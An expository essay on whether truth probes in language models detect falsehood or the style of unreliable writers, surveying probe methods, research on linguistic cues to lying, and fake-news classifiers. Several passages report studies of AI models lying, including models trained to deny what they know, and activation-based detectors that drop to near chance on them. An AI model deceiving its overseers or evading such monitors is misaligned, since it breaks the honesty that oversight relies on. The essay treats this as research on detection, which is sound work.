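# Do truth representations in language models track falsehood or the style of unreliable writers?

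## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece, computing long lists of numbers to make each prediction. Researchers have found that a very simple classifier, called a truth probe, can often use those numbers alone to identify whether a sentence the model has just processed is true. Developers would like to use truth probes to catch a model's errors, and perhaps even its lies. But true and false sentences tend to come from different people, who write differently, so it is hard to know whether the probes respond to truth or to style.

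Sound travels more than four times as fast in water as in air, but an encyclopedia with an error in it might print "The speed of sound is higher in air than in water." A careless poster might make the same claim by writing "ok so sound goes WAY faster in air then in water, look it up!!!" A detector of falsehood should give both sentences a low score, while a detector of unreliable writers should give a low score only to the post. On a test set whose false sentences mostly came from careless posters, the two detectors could look equally good.

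### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with those of the tokens before it and adds the result to that token's vector, so the last token's vector gradually comes to contain information about the whole sentence. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

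A linear probe turns an activation *h* into a single score:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The dot product *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. A positive score counts as "true". The weights define the truth direction. Moving an activation along *w* raises its score, and moving it at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged.

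The experimenter also has to choose a token and a layer. Most choose the last token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took activations from Llama-2-13B at layer 15, at the full stop that ends the statement. They had first found that swapping activations around that position between a true and a false prompt changed the model's verdict. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers across all its models and datasets.

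To find *w*, the experimenter feeds the model statements with known labels, records the activations and fits the weights, usually in one of two ways. Logistic regression converts each score *s* into a probability, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. It then searches for the weights that minimise

−Σ [ *y* log σ(*s*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*s*)) ]

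where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Confident mistakes cost the most. The recipe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) is typical: take the final token's activation at one layer, subtract the average activation, fit *w* on 70% of the statements and test on the rest. Centring the data in this way lets the experimenter drop *b*.

The other method needs no search. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and subtracts:

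*w* = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then *w* is (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the score. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, *b* is −4. A new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

The two methods can give different directions. Logistic regression uses every training example, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can separate the groups better when their averages are a poor guide. But Marks and Tegmark point out that if the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another feature, logistic regression tilts *w* away from truth to cancel the overlap, while the difference of means can stay on it. Both methods rely only on the labels, so each finds whatever separates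 the two groups of statements.

### Measuring separation

Accuracy depends on where the experimenter sets the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. For example, if three true statements score 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3 and two false ones score 0.5 and −1.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector 1, and a perfectly reversed detector 0.

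Psychologists who compare the wording of liars and truth-tellers more often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation. If truth-tellers used 9 first-person pronouns per hundred words and liars used 8, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, *d* would be 0.2. When both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, *d* can be converted to AUROC. A *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and even a *d* of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, corresponds to only 0.71.

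A probe's high accuracy means little if a simple classifier can match it without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score a classifier reaches from simple features of the input. For truth datasets, those features were counts of words and short strings of characters. The floor was 46% accuracy, no better than guessing, on statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". It was 99% on "x is larger than y", presumably because some number words usually belong to the larger number. A probe accuracy of 97% would therefore be far above the floor for cities but below it for numbers.

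Most of the eleven datasets that Garg checked had floors near chance, so surface wording cannot explain a high probe score on them. But many of the sentences come from templates, which hold style constant, so these results don't rule out that style affects the probe.

### Three readings of a truth probe

A probe may respond to whether a particular statement is true (the statement-truth reading) or to signs of what kind of writer produced the text (the writer-reliability reading). A writer's reliability is the share of their statements that are true. The second idea comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that models learn to group truthful sources by features their texts share. The paper left open whether those features amount to truth or only accompany it.

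A probe might also track a confounder, which is some other property that correlates with truth in its training data. Style is only one candidate. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests for three more: how much probability the model assigns to the text, whether a statement agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether an answer follows the instructions. Marks and Tegmark concede that because their statements are uncontroversial, they cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

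Perplexity is a standard measure of likelihood. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token. If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Higher values mean the text is harder for the model to predict.

The readings agree about sober truths and careless falsehoods. They part company over the other two combinations.

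| Sentence | Statement truth | Writer reliability | Likelihood, as one other confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, sober | High score | High score | Usually high |
| True, careless | High score | Low score | Low if the spelling is unusual |
| False, sober | Low score | High score | High if many people repeat the claim |
| False, careless | Low score | Low score | Usually low |

A single probe can also mix truth and style. Suppose activations record truth on one axis (+1 or −1) and style on another (+1 for sober, −1 for careless), and 90% of the true training statements are sober, compared with 10% of the false ones. The difference of means is then (2, 1.6). A probe using this direction gives a careless truth a score of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and a sober falsehood −0.4, so it narrowly gets both right. If the model records style twice as strongly, as +2 or −2, the difference of means becomes (2, 3.2)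 and the scores become −4.4 and +4.4. The probe now gets both wrong, but it still correctly classifies 90% of statements like its training data.

Real probes sometimes fail outside their training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, fitted a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It reached 82% accuracy there and 54% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Probes fitted on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on unfamiliar tasks. The drop shows that the first probe had fitted something peculiar to TruthfulQA, but not what that was.

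The closest real-data counterpart to the sound example comes from medicine. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to lower-case chat with "tbh" and "lol". Probes fitted on the textbook versions lost an average of 0.095 AUROC on the other styles. This modest loss counts against the idea that the probes detect only style. But each AUROC compares true and false texts in the same style, so a probe that scored every chatty text lower by the same amount would show no loss. Comparing chatty true texts with false textbook ones would be more informative.

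Clumsy writing can also make a probe's score for a true statement uninformative, rather than reliably low. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos, scrambled word order or translated statements, then trained and tested their probes on the altered text. True and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose.

### Cues within a writer and between writers

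Linguistic cues are measurable features of wording that might indicate falsehood. A within-writer cue distinguishes between statements by the same person, such as a witness who sounds different when lying. Cues that distinguish one writer from another are called between-writer cues. For example, Joshi and colleagues contrast the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with InfoWars, a conspiracy site whose prose readers can recognise without identifying a particular falsehood.

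A classifier can score fairly well using only between-writer cues, even if it cannot tell a writer's true statements from the same writer's false ones. Suppose two writers produce equal numbers of statements, and 90% of the first writer's are true but only 30% of the second's. A classifier that identifies the writer perfectly, and labels all of the first writer's statements true and all of the second's false, is right on 90% of the first writer's statements and 70% of the second's, or 80% overall. Within either writer's statements, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

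Research on deceptive text has had the same problem. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, name two possible confounders in studies of fake product reviews: whether the texts come from more than one source, and whether the reviewers own the product. If the genuine reviews came from one website and the fake ones from paid recruits, a classifier could succeed by recognising the website.

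The distinction between within-writer and between-writer contrasts is less clear for language models. One model can give a true answer as itself and a false one as a flat-earther, as the models tested by von Klinski and colleagues do. Because the same network produced both answers, the contrast looks like one within a writer. But the model may also have adopted a flat-earther's style, in which case the answers would also differ in the cues that distinguish one writer from another.

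### False statements and lies

Researchers offer probes as detectors of both falsehood and lying, which are different. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. A lie can therefore be true, as in Sartre's story *The Wall*, where a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there. A person can also say something false without lying, for example by sincerely reporting weapons that don't exist.

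In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to language models. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts, and it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to convince someone. They treat the answer a model gives consistently when the prompt doesn't pressure it to lie as its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead.

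This creates a labelling problem for probes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, observe that a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. They trained 13 models to deny things that the models' own written reasoning showed they knew. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models when a prompt had told them to lie. Strategic deception is narrower than lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the term only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, which excludes a model that is simply wrong.

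A conflict between a probe and the model's answer doesn't prove that the model is lying, either. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with answers in two older models and found that most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. They also warn that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects.

The distinction also matters for style. Liars know that what they are saying is false, so any trace that lying leaves in their wording is a within-writer cue. Unreliable writers often believe what they write, and the features that mark their text are between-writer cues.

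A probe that tracked style would misjudge false statements that are well written and true ones that are badly written. Chatbots write in much the same polished prose whether they are right or wrong, so the probe would have little basis for detecting errors in their output, where developers most want a warning. It would do harm on text from the public, for example by rating a patient's correct description of a symptom as less likely to be true because it uses chat spelling. A developer who steered a model along a style direction might get answers that sound more like an encyclopedia but contain the same mistakes.

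## Whether liars write differently from truth-tellers

If lying changes how people write, a model trained on human text could learn the signs, and a truth probe could respond to them. Psychologists have counted words to find such signs for half a century. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, traces the first computer study to 1974, when Knapp, Hart and Dennis ran statements through a word-counting program. Most of the cues they counted differed between truths and lies as expected, but larger collections of evidence have since given much weaker support for such cues.

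### Why lying might leave traces

A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch how the listener takes it, whereas a truthful witness can recall what happened. According to the mental-effort theory, this extra work makes lies shorter, simpler and less varied. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues compare "I walked home" with "Usually I take the bus, but it was such a nice day". They expected liars to favour the first kind of sentence, because simple actions are easier to string together than false evaluations. They therefore predicted that liars would use more motion verbs ("walk", "go") and fewer exclusive words ("but", "except", "without"), which separate what belongs in a story from what doesn't.

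According to the emotional theory, liars feel guilty and fear being caught. It predicts that lies contain more words such as "hate" and "worthless", and more denials such as "no" and "never". According to the distancing theory, people use "I" to claim a statement as their own. It predicts that liars who feel uneasy about a statement, or who never had the experience they describe, will avoid "I", "me" and "my" and talk more about other people.

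Hauch adds predictions from research on memory and self-presentation. People recalling a real event should mention more sights, sounds, times and places than people making one up. Liars should also sound less certain, using words like "maybe" more often and "always" less often, because they are less committed to their claims.

The opposite of some of these predictions was also plausible. For example, many researchers had expected lies to contain more references to thinking, since an invented event comes from thought rather than perception. Hauch predicted fewer, because people who recall real events often explain how they remember them, for instance that they worked out the date from a birthday.

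### What the first large reviews found

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying, mostly aspects of behaviour or voice rather than wording. Most cues had no reliable connection with lying, and Hauch puts the median effect at 0.10 standard deviations. Liars' answers were about as long as truth-tellers' (a difference of 0.03, from 49 estimates). Liars made slightly more negative statements and complaints (0.21) and were less likely to admit that they had forgotten something (0.42, from only five estimates).

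Newman and colleagues instead combined many weak cues into one score that same year. They ran five experiments with 287 students, who produced 568 texts. In three experiments, students spoke on video, typed or wrote by hand, arguing for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view in varying order. In the fourth, students described people they liked and disliked, once honestly and once as if their feelings were reversed. In the fifth, half of the 60 students took a dollar bill from a book, and all 60 told an interrogator they had not.

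The researchers analysed the texts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that compares each word with a dictionary of more than 2,000 words sorted into categories. They kept 29 categories, leaving out those that reflected the topic, such as religion and death. They then fitted a classifier on four experiments and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each experiment served once as the test. The classifier was right 61% of the time, or 67% when the topic stayed the same. Liars referred less to themselves and to others, used more negative emotion words and told less complex stories.

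The classifier's 61% accuracy on an experiment it was not trained on is evidence of a pattern, though a weak one. The researchers corrected misspellings before counting, so careless spelling does not explain the pattern. One part of it became popular advice. In UT Austin's *Word Choice Detects Everything From Love to Lies to Leadership* (2011), Pennebaker, one of Newman's co-authors, said that people who tell the truth "use 'I' more".

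People do worse without a computer. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the judgements of more than 24,000 people and found an average accuracy of 54%. People correctly classified 61% of truths and 48% of lies. If truths and lies are equally common, people call about 57% of statements true, so part of their success with truths comes from a tendency to believe what they hear.

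People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as a liar's supposed reluctance to make eye contact, or because the real signs are faint. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) and favoured the view that the signs are faint. Training can help a little. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 studies and found that training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was larger when the training covered the content of statements rather than body language.

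### Seventy-nine cues from 44 studies

The fullest test of the word-count theories is the first half of Hauch's dissertation. Hauch searched for studies up to February 2012 that had used software to compare true and deceptive accounts, and found 44 usable datasets from 3,780 people. All but four of the datasets were in English. Together they covered 79 cues that researchers had tested at least four times each.

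Hauch measured each difference as Hedges's *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the cue was more common in truths than in lies. The table gives the main results, excluding any outliers Hauch removed.

| Cue | Prediction for lies | Studies | Pooled *g* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Fewer | 42 | 0.24 | As predicted |
| Variety of content words | Less | 7 | 0.48 | As predicted |
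| Exclusive words | Fewer | 18 | 0.24 | As predicted |
| Writing errors | More | 8 | −0.01 | No reliable difference |
| Tentative words | More | 19 | 0.13 | Opposite |
| Certainty words | Fewer | 18 | −0.06 | No reliable difference |
| Negative emotion words | More | 24 | −0.18 | As predicted |
| "I", "me", "my" | Fewer | 22 | −0.06 | No reliable difference |
| All first-person pronouns | Fewer | 22 | 0.14 | As predicted |
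| Third-person pronouns | More | 26 | −0.10 | As predicted |
| Words for insight ("think", "know") | Fewer | 15 | 0.13 | As predicted |
| Words for time | Fewer | 23 | 0.03 | No reliable difference |

The results fit the mental-effort theory best, but some of its predictions failed. Liars' words were no shorter than truth-tellers', and in nine studies liars wrote more sentences (−0.33), where the theory predicts fewer. Support for the emotional theory comes mostly from words for anger (−0.27). Liars and truth-tellers didn't differ in their use of words for anxiety and sadness, which fit guilt and fear at least as well as anger words do.

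The prediction that liars would use more tentative language failed, as truth-tellers used slightly more words such as "perhaps" and "seem". DePaulo's review had found that liars *seemed* less certain to observers, so a liar may convey doubt through voice or manner rather than words. Hauch suggests that liars avoid tentative words because they think hedging will make them less credible. This is plausible, but Hauch knew of no evidence that liars use such a strategy. A theory that can explain either result is also little help in building a detector.

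The result for writing errors matters more for truth probes than its size suggests. If misspellings are linked with falsehood, it is probably because unreliable writers are careless, not because lying makes people misspell. But Derrick and colleagues (2012), whose study is in Hauch's collection, recorded keystrokes and found that people edited their typing slightly more when lying (−0.12). Those edits could have removed errors before anyone counted them.

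Across all 1,093 results, the average effect was −0.01 because positive and negative values cancelled. The average size, ignoring sign, was 0.26, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. Hauch describes this as the most the cues could have achieved if every result had gone in the predicted direction. Even that figure contains a good deal of noise. The median study had 103 accounts, and if half of them were lies, chance alone would produce an average absolute effect of about 0.16 for a cue unrelated to lying.

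### How the setting changes the cues

Hauch next sorted the studies by the situation in which people lied. Some cues became clearer the more the liar and the listener interacted. When two people held a conversation, liars used far fewer words than truth-tellers (0.69), used more negative emotion words (−0.48) and used "I" less often (0.34). But when nobody was there to respond, liars used "I" more often than truth-tellers (−0.22).

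The differences also depended on the topic. Lies were shorter than truths only in accounts of negative events, such as a wrongdoing (0.54), whereas exclusive words separated truths from lies better when the event was neutral (0.47). Liars used more negative emotion words than truth-tellers when describing personal experiences, but not when describing a video or stating an opinion.

Motivation had a less consistent effect. Liars with no incentive to succeed used fewer words than truth-tellers (0.47), but the difference was much smaller for liars with a moderate or strong incentive (0.19 and 0.18). This fits the idea that people who care about the outcome control their words better. However, strongly motivated liars also used many more negative emotion words than truth-tellers (−0.56), which goes against that idea, though few studies had tested such liars.

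The difference in length was only 0.10 in typed accounts, compared with 0.26 in speech and 0.33 in handwritten accounts. This is especially relevant to language models, which learn mostly from typed text. Hauch warns that these comparisons overlap. For example, studies of typed lies also tended to involve communication by computer, so it is hard to say which feature weakened the cue.

The most revealing comparison is between experiments in which each participant both lied and told the truth and experiments in which some participants lied and others told the truth. Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues report separate results for the two designs in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, the article version of the same meta-analysis.

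| Cue | Same people lied and told the truth | Different people did each |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.28 | −0.70 |
| Negations | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Negative emotion words | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| Words for insight | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Third-person pronouns | −0.11 | −0.34 |

All six cues behaved as the theories predict in studies where the same people both lied and told the truth, but only third-person pronouns clearly did so in studies that compared different people. Part of the explanation may be that some people are talkative or say "I" a lot, and comparing people with themselves removes those differences. Such differences would weaken the cues between strangers but not reverse them, so the reversals for "I" and for negations suggest that the two groups of studies also differed in their tasks or participants. The results offer little help in detecting lies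 from a single text by a stranger, with no honest sample for comparison.

Individual studies show that the cues can be quite specific. *On lying and being lied to* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) analysed 242 transcripts of text chats. Liars wrote more words than truth-tellers and used more words for seeing and touching, but they used fewer pronouns for themselves, as the distancing theory predicts. *Untangling a Web of Lies* (Ludwig, van Laer and colleagues, 2016) studied business partners who deceived a company by e-mail in a reward scheme. These partners flattered their account managers, gave their arguments too much structure and quickly copied the managers' writing style. A deceiver who imitates an honest correspondent would be hard to catch with any detector that relies on style.

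Language and culture can also reverse a cue. Hauch cites Taylor and colleagues (2011), who found that White British participants used first-person pronouns most when telling the truth, while North African participants used them most when lying.

### Whether the published effects are too large

In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that even these modest figures may make the cues look stronger than they are. Luke simulated how research on deception cues accumulates and concluded that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power could greatly inflate many reported effects.

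Suppose a cue's true effect is 0.1 and each study compares 50 liars with 50 truth-tellers. An estimate would have to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. Only about 7% of studies would find a significant effect in the right direction, and their estimates would average about 0.48. If journals published only those studies, readers would think the cue was nearly five times as strong as it is.

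Hauch had already checked for publication bias and thought it unlikely to threaten the conclusions. Twelve cues gave significantly different results in published and unpublished studies, and for seven of them the unpublished effects were larger. This counts against the simple explanation that large effects get published and small ones don't. But 11 of the 17 unpublished studies were conference presentations, which researchers may also choose for their striking results. Seven of the 44 studies reported only their significant findings. Hauch also had to exclude 54 articles, mostly because they reported too little data, and we don't know how including them would have changed the results.

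Truth-tellers used the word "I" more than liars did in published studies (0.19), in line with Pennebaker's advice, but less in unpublished ones (−0.29). The difference disappears when all the studies are combined, so someone who read only the published ones would overestimate the evidence for this cue.

Some estimates also changed as evidence accumulated. *Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 13 studies that used LIWC. Exclusive words had an effect of 0.36 in that analysis and 0.24 in the later, larger one. Truth-tellers referred to other people more often in the earlier analysis, as in Newman's experiments, but liars used more third-person pronouns in the later one. The two categories don't match exactly, but the two results can hardly both support the distancing theory.

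### Classifiers trained on lies

Computer scientists let a classifier find whatever combination of words distinguishes deceptive from truthful text, instead of testing one theory-based cue at a time. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 positive TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and paid online workers to invent another 400. Their best classifier labelled nearly 90% correctly, while three human judges labelled between 53% and 62% correctly.

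This success is weaker evidence about lying than it first appears, because the words behind it reflect differences in content and knowledge more than in style. Real guests wrote about bathrooms, floors and locations, while the paid writers, who may never have seen the hotel, mentioned husbands and vacations. The invented reviews also used "I" more, contrary to the distancing theory.

The two sets of reviews also came from different people on different websites. Soldner and colleagues identified this and product ownership as possible confounders, and varied each factor separately to measure its effect. Their classifiers were 60% to 70% accurate when the reviews differed only in honesty, and 84% to 87% accurate when the genuine and fake reviews also came from different sources. Much of the success on mixed collections may therefore come from recognising where a text originated.

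Classifiers also lose accuracy when the topic changes. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, trained a classifier on hotel reviews and tested it on reviews of restaurants and doctors. It performed fairly well on restaurant reviews, which share much of their vocabulary with hotel reviews, but poorly on reviews of doctors.

Language models have improved the accuracy of lie detection, but they still struggle with kinds of statements they weren't trained on. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, on true and false opinions, personal memories and plans. When trained on all three kinds, the model was right almost 80% of the time. When trained on two and tested on the third, its accuracy fell to around chance. If all lies shared the same linguistic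 features, the model should have done better than chance on the third kind.

Bias returns when the model has no special training, sometimes in the opposite direction from people's. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, asked AI systems to judge whether people in recordings were lying or telling the truth. With recordings of interrogations, the systems judged most statements to be lies, so they identified 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truths. Their average accuracy was 53%, almost exactly the human figure.

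### Which cues hold up

Exclusive words are the best supported of the simple cues. Newman's theory predicted the effect in advance, and the effect remained, though smaller, after outliers were removed and more studies were added. Exclusive words are not among the 20 cues that Hauch and colleagues list as varying in effect with study design, or the 12 they list as varying with publication. Yet the effect is small, results from individual studies range from −0.24 to 0.81, and almost all the evidence is in English. Greater variety of content words has a larger average effect, but that average comes from only seven studies.

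Liars also used more third-person pronouns and more emotion words of all kinds, even when the liars and truth-tellers were different people. Both differences appeared in published and unpublished studies. After Hauch removed outliers, the effects were only −0.10 and −0.11. Far more studies have measured length, but its effect nearly disappears between strangers and reverses in Hancock's chat transcripts.

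What people say may distinguish truths from lies better than how they say it. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a method that courts in several countries accept, trained raters judge whether a statement contains features such as spontaneous corrections or admissions of forgetting. Hauch reports that Amado and colleagues (2015), using 18 published studies, found medium to large effects for nearly all of these criteria in children's statements. But *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* found that another method that relies on human raters, Scientific Content Analysis, couldn't separate truths from lies, and advised against using it.

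A language model's training data contains few of the conditions that make lies easier to spot. Most of it is text typed by strangers, with no interviewer and no honest sample from the same person for comparison. The difference in length between lies and truths was 0.10 in typed accounts and 0.07 when the comparison was between different people. A model might still combine many weak cues, as Newman's classifier did, but FLAN-T5's failure to transfer suggests that it would learn different cues for each kind of lie. A truth probe that works across many topics therefore probably doesn't work by detecting a general style of lying.

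## Whether unreliable and low-quality writing has a recognisable style

Writers who are often wrong may be easier to recognise than individual lies, because a gossip site and a news agency sound different even in true articles. Most research on detecting "fake news" from its wording has measured this difference between publishers, so its high accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem that wording reveals falsehood.

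### The vocabulary of unreliable news

*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) compared about 14,000 articles from news agencies and newspapers with about 60,000 from seven satire, hoax and propaganda sites. The average unreliable article contained seven times as many swear words as a trusted one, nearly seven times as many instances of "you" and twice as many of "I". It also had slightly more superlatives and hedges, and fewer than half as many numbers.

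The result for "I" is the opposite of what Newman and colleagues found in their experiments, where liars referred to themselves less. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that editors at trusted outlets remove personal language, which would make "I" a sign of an unreliable news article even though it is slight evidence of a witness's honesty.

Some of these differences have little to do with deception. Swearing and "I" were most common in satire, which isn't meant to be believed. The unreliable articles were also about a third longer (724 tokens on average, against 541). If the ratios compare raw counts per article, as the paper's description suggests, length alone could explain the small ratios, including the 1.19 for hedges.

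Part of the difference between unreliable and reliable writing is genre. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,427 articles from five propaganda sites that appeared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with newspaper articles about the war. An automatic classifier labelled more than three-quarters of the propaganda as opinion, and the share of straight reporting was over six times as high in the newspapers. But people who read a French sample found false information in at most 30% of the propaganda articles. A detector that flagged all the propaganda would therefore be recognising partisan commentary, much of which contained no factual errors that these readers noticed.

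A precisely worded claim can still be false. *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) gives the example "the Eiffel Tower is 96 meters high", which is precise but wrong. Vague language makes a claim harder to refute, but careful writers also use it to admit uncertainty.

### How a classifier can learn the publisher instead

Checking thousands of articles by hand takes too long, so most large datasets label each article according to the website that published it. Experimenters then split the articles at random into training and test data, so nearly every site has articles in both. If every page of one hoax site ends with the same invitation to subscribe, a classifier can learn to associate that sentence with the label "unreliable" and classify the site's test articles correctly without learning anything about hoaxes in general. It could use the site's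 name, regular bylines or usual subjects in the same way.

The labels in unreliable-news datasets encourage classifiers to recognise the source. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail article reporting that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report is accurate and close to what the BBC published that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail has a low rating for factual reporting. A classifier can predict that label consistently only by recognising the newspaper.

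Researchers can measure the problem by keeping whole publishers out of the training data. Three studies tested classifiers with and without this restriction. BERT and RoBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained further as classifiers. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items that should be flagged that were.

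| Study and classifier | Publishers seen in training | New publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues: words and phrases, four types of news | F1 0.91 | F1 0.65 |
| Zhou and colleagues: RoBERTa, headline only | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues: RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Przybyła: words and phrases | 99.1% | 70.8% |
| Przybyła: BERT | 99.8% | 79.6% |
| Przybyła: style features | 92.7% | 81.0% |
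| Przybyła: neural network that averages sentence scores | 89.9% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give an F1 of 0.26 in the first row and about 50% accuracy in the others. Every classifier got worse on new publishers, and the two that had looked nearly perfect in Przybyła's study lost 20 and 28 percentage points. The results also depend heavily on which publishers are left out. Across five such choices, the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' best classifier had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

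The bottom four rows come from *Capturing the Style of Fake News* (Przybyła, 2020), which has the best evidence that unreliable publishers share a style. Przybyła collected 103,219 documents from 205 sites that fact-checkers had listed as fake or as impostors and from 18 widely trusted outlets. The style classifier used capital letters, sentence lengths, broad categories of vocabulary and sequences of parts of speech, but not individual words. It correctly labelled 81% of documents from sites it hadn't seen in training. Emotional vocabulary, such as "idiots" and "outrage", pushed its score towards "unreliable".

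Przybyła suspects that even this classifier learned some habits of individual sites, because leftover website text remained in the documents. Its errors also suggest that it responded to tone. It rated Fox News and TheBlaze as the least reliable of the trusted outlets. The unreliable source it rated highest was The Times Mexico, an impostor site that mixed invented stories with articles copied from reputable publishers.

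In Przybyła's results, leaving whole topics out of training lowered every classifier's score by about one point or less, which suggests that topic had little effect. However, the same publishers appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could have recognised a familiar site writing about a new subject. Topic leakage is clearer in FakeNewsNet, a collection built from fact-checkers' verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found that "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" were among the words that most strongly predicted an unreliable article in it, because the fact-checkers had examined so much celebrity gossip. A classifier that used only word counts from headlines reached 78% accuracy, nearly as high as the 81% reached by a BERT-based model that used the whole article.

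The same warning applies to newer models. Faye and colleagues report that RoBERTa separated propaganda from newspapers with 99.7% accuracy, but they think this probably reflects overfitting. A simple method based on word frequencies had reached 98.5% on the same articles.

### Partisan style is easier to detect than falsehood

Holding out publishers stops a classifier from memorising them, but it can still recognise a type of publisher. Ruling that out requires articles that have been fact-checked individually. Five BuzzFeed journalists checked everything that nine publishers posted on Facebook on seven weekdays before the 2016 US election. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, recovered 1,627 of the articles. Three of the publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left, and three were hyperpartisan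 on the right. The journalists had rated 299 of the articles as mostly false or a mixture of true and false, all but eight of them from hyperpartisan publishers.

The researchers trained classifiers on features such as short character sequences, function words, readability scores and the number of links, and tested them only on publishers absent from the training data. The classifiers separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with 75% accuracy. Left-wing and right-wing articles resembled each other more than either resembled mainstream articles. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still identified 74% of them as hyperpartisan.

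Among the hyperpartisan articles alone, style was almost useless for finding the false ones. Classifying articles by style was 55% accurate, while labelling every article true would have been 61% accurate. The best F1 score that style achieved for false articles was 0.46, compared with 0.56 for labelling every article false.

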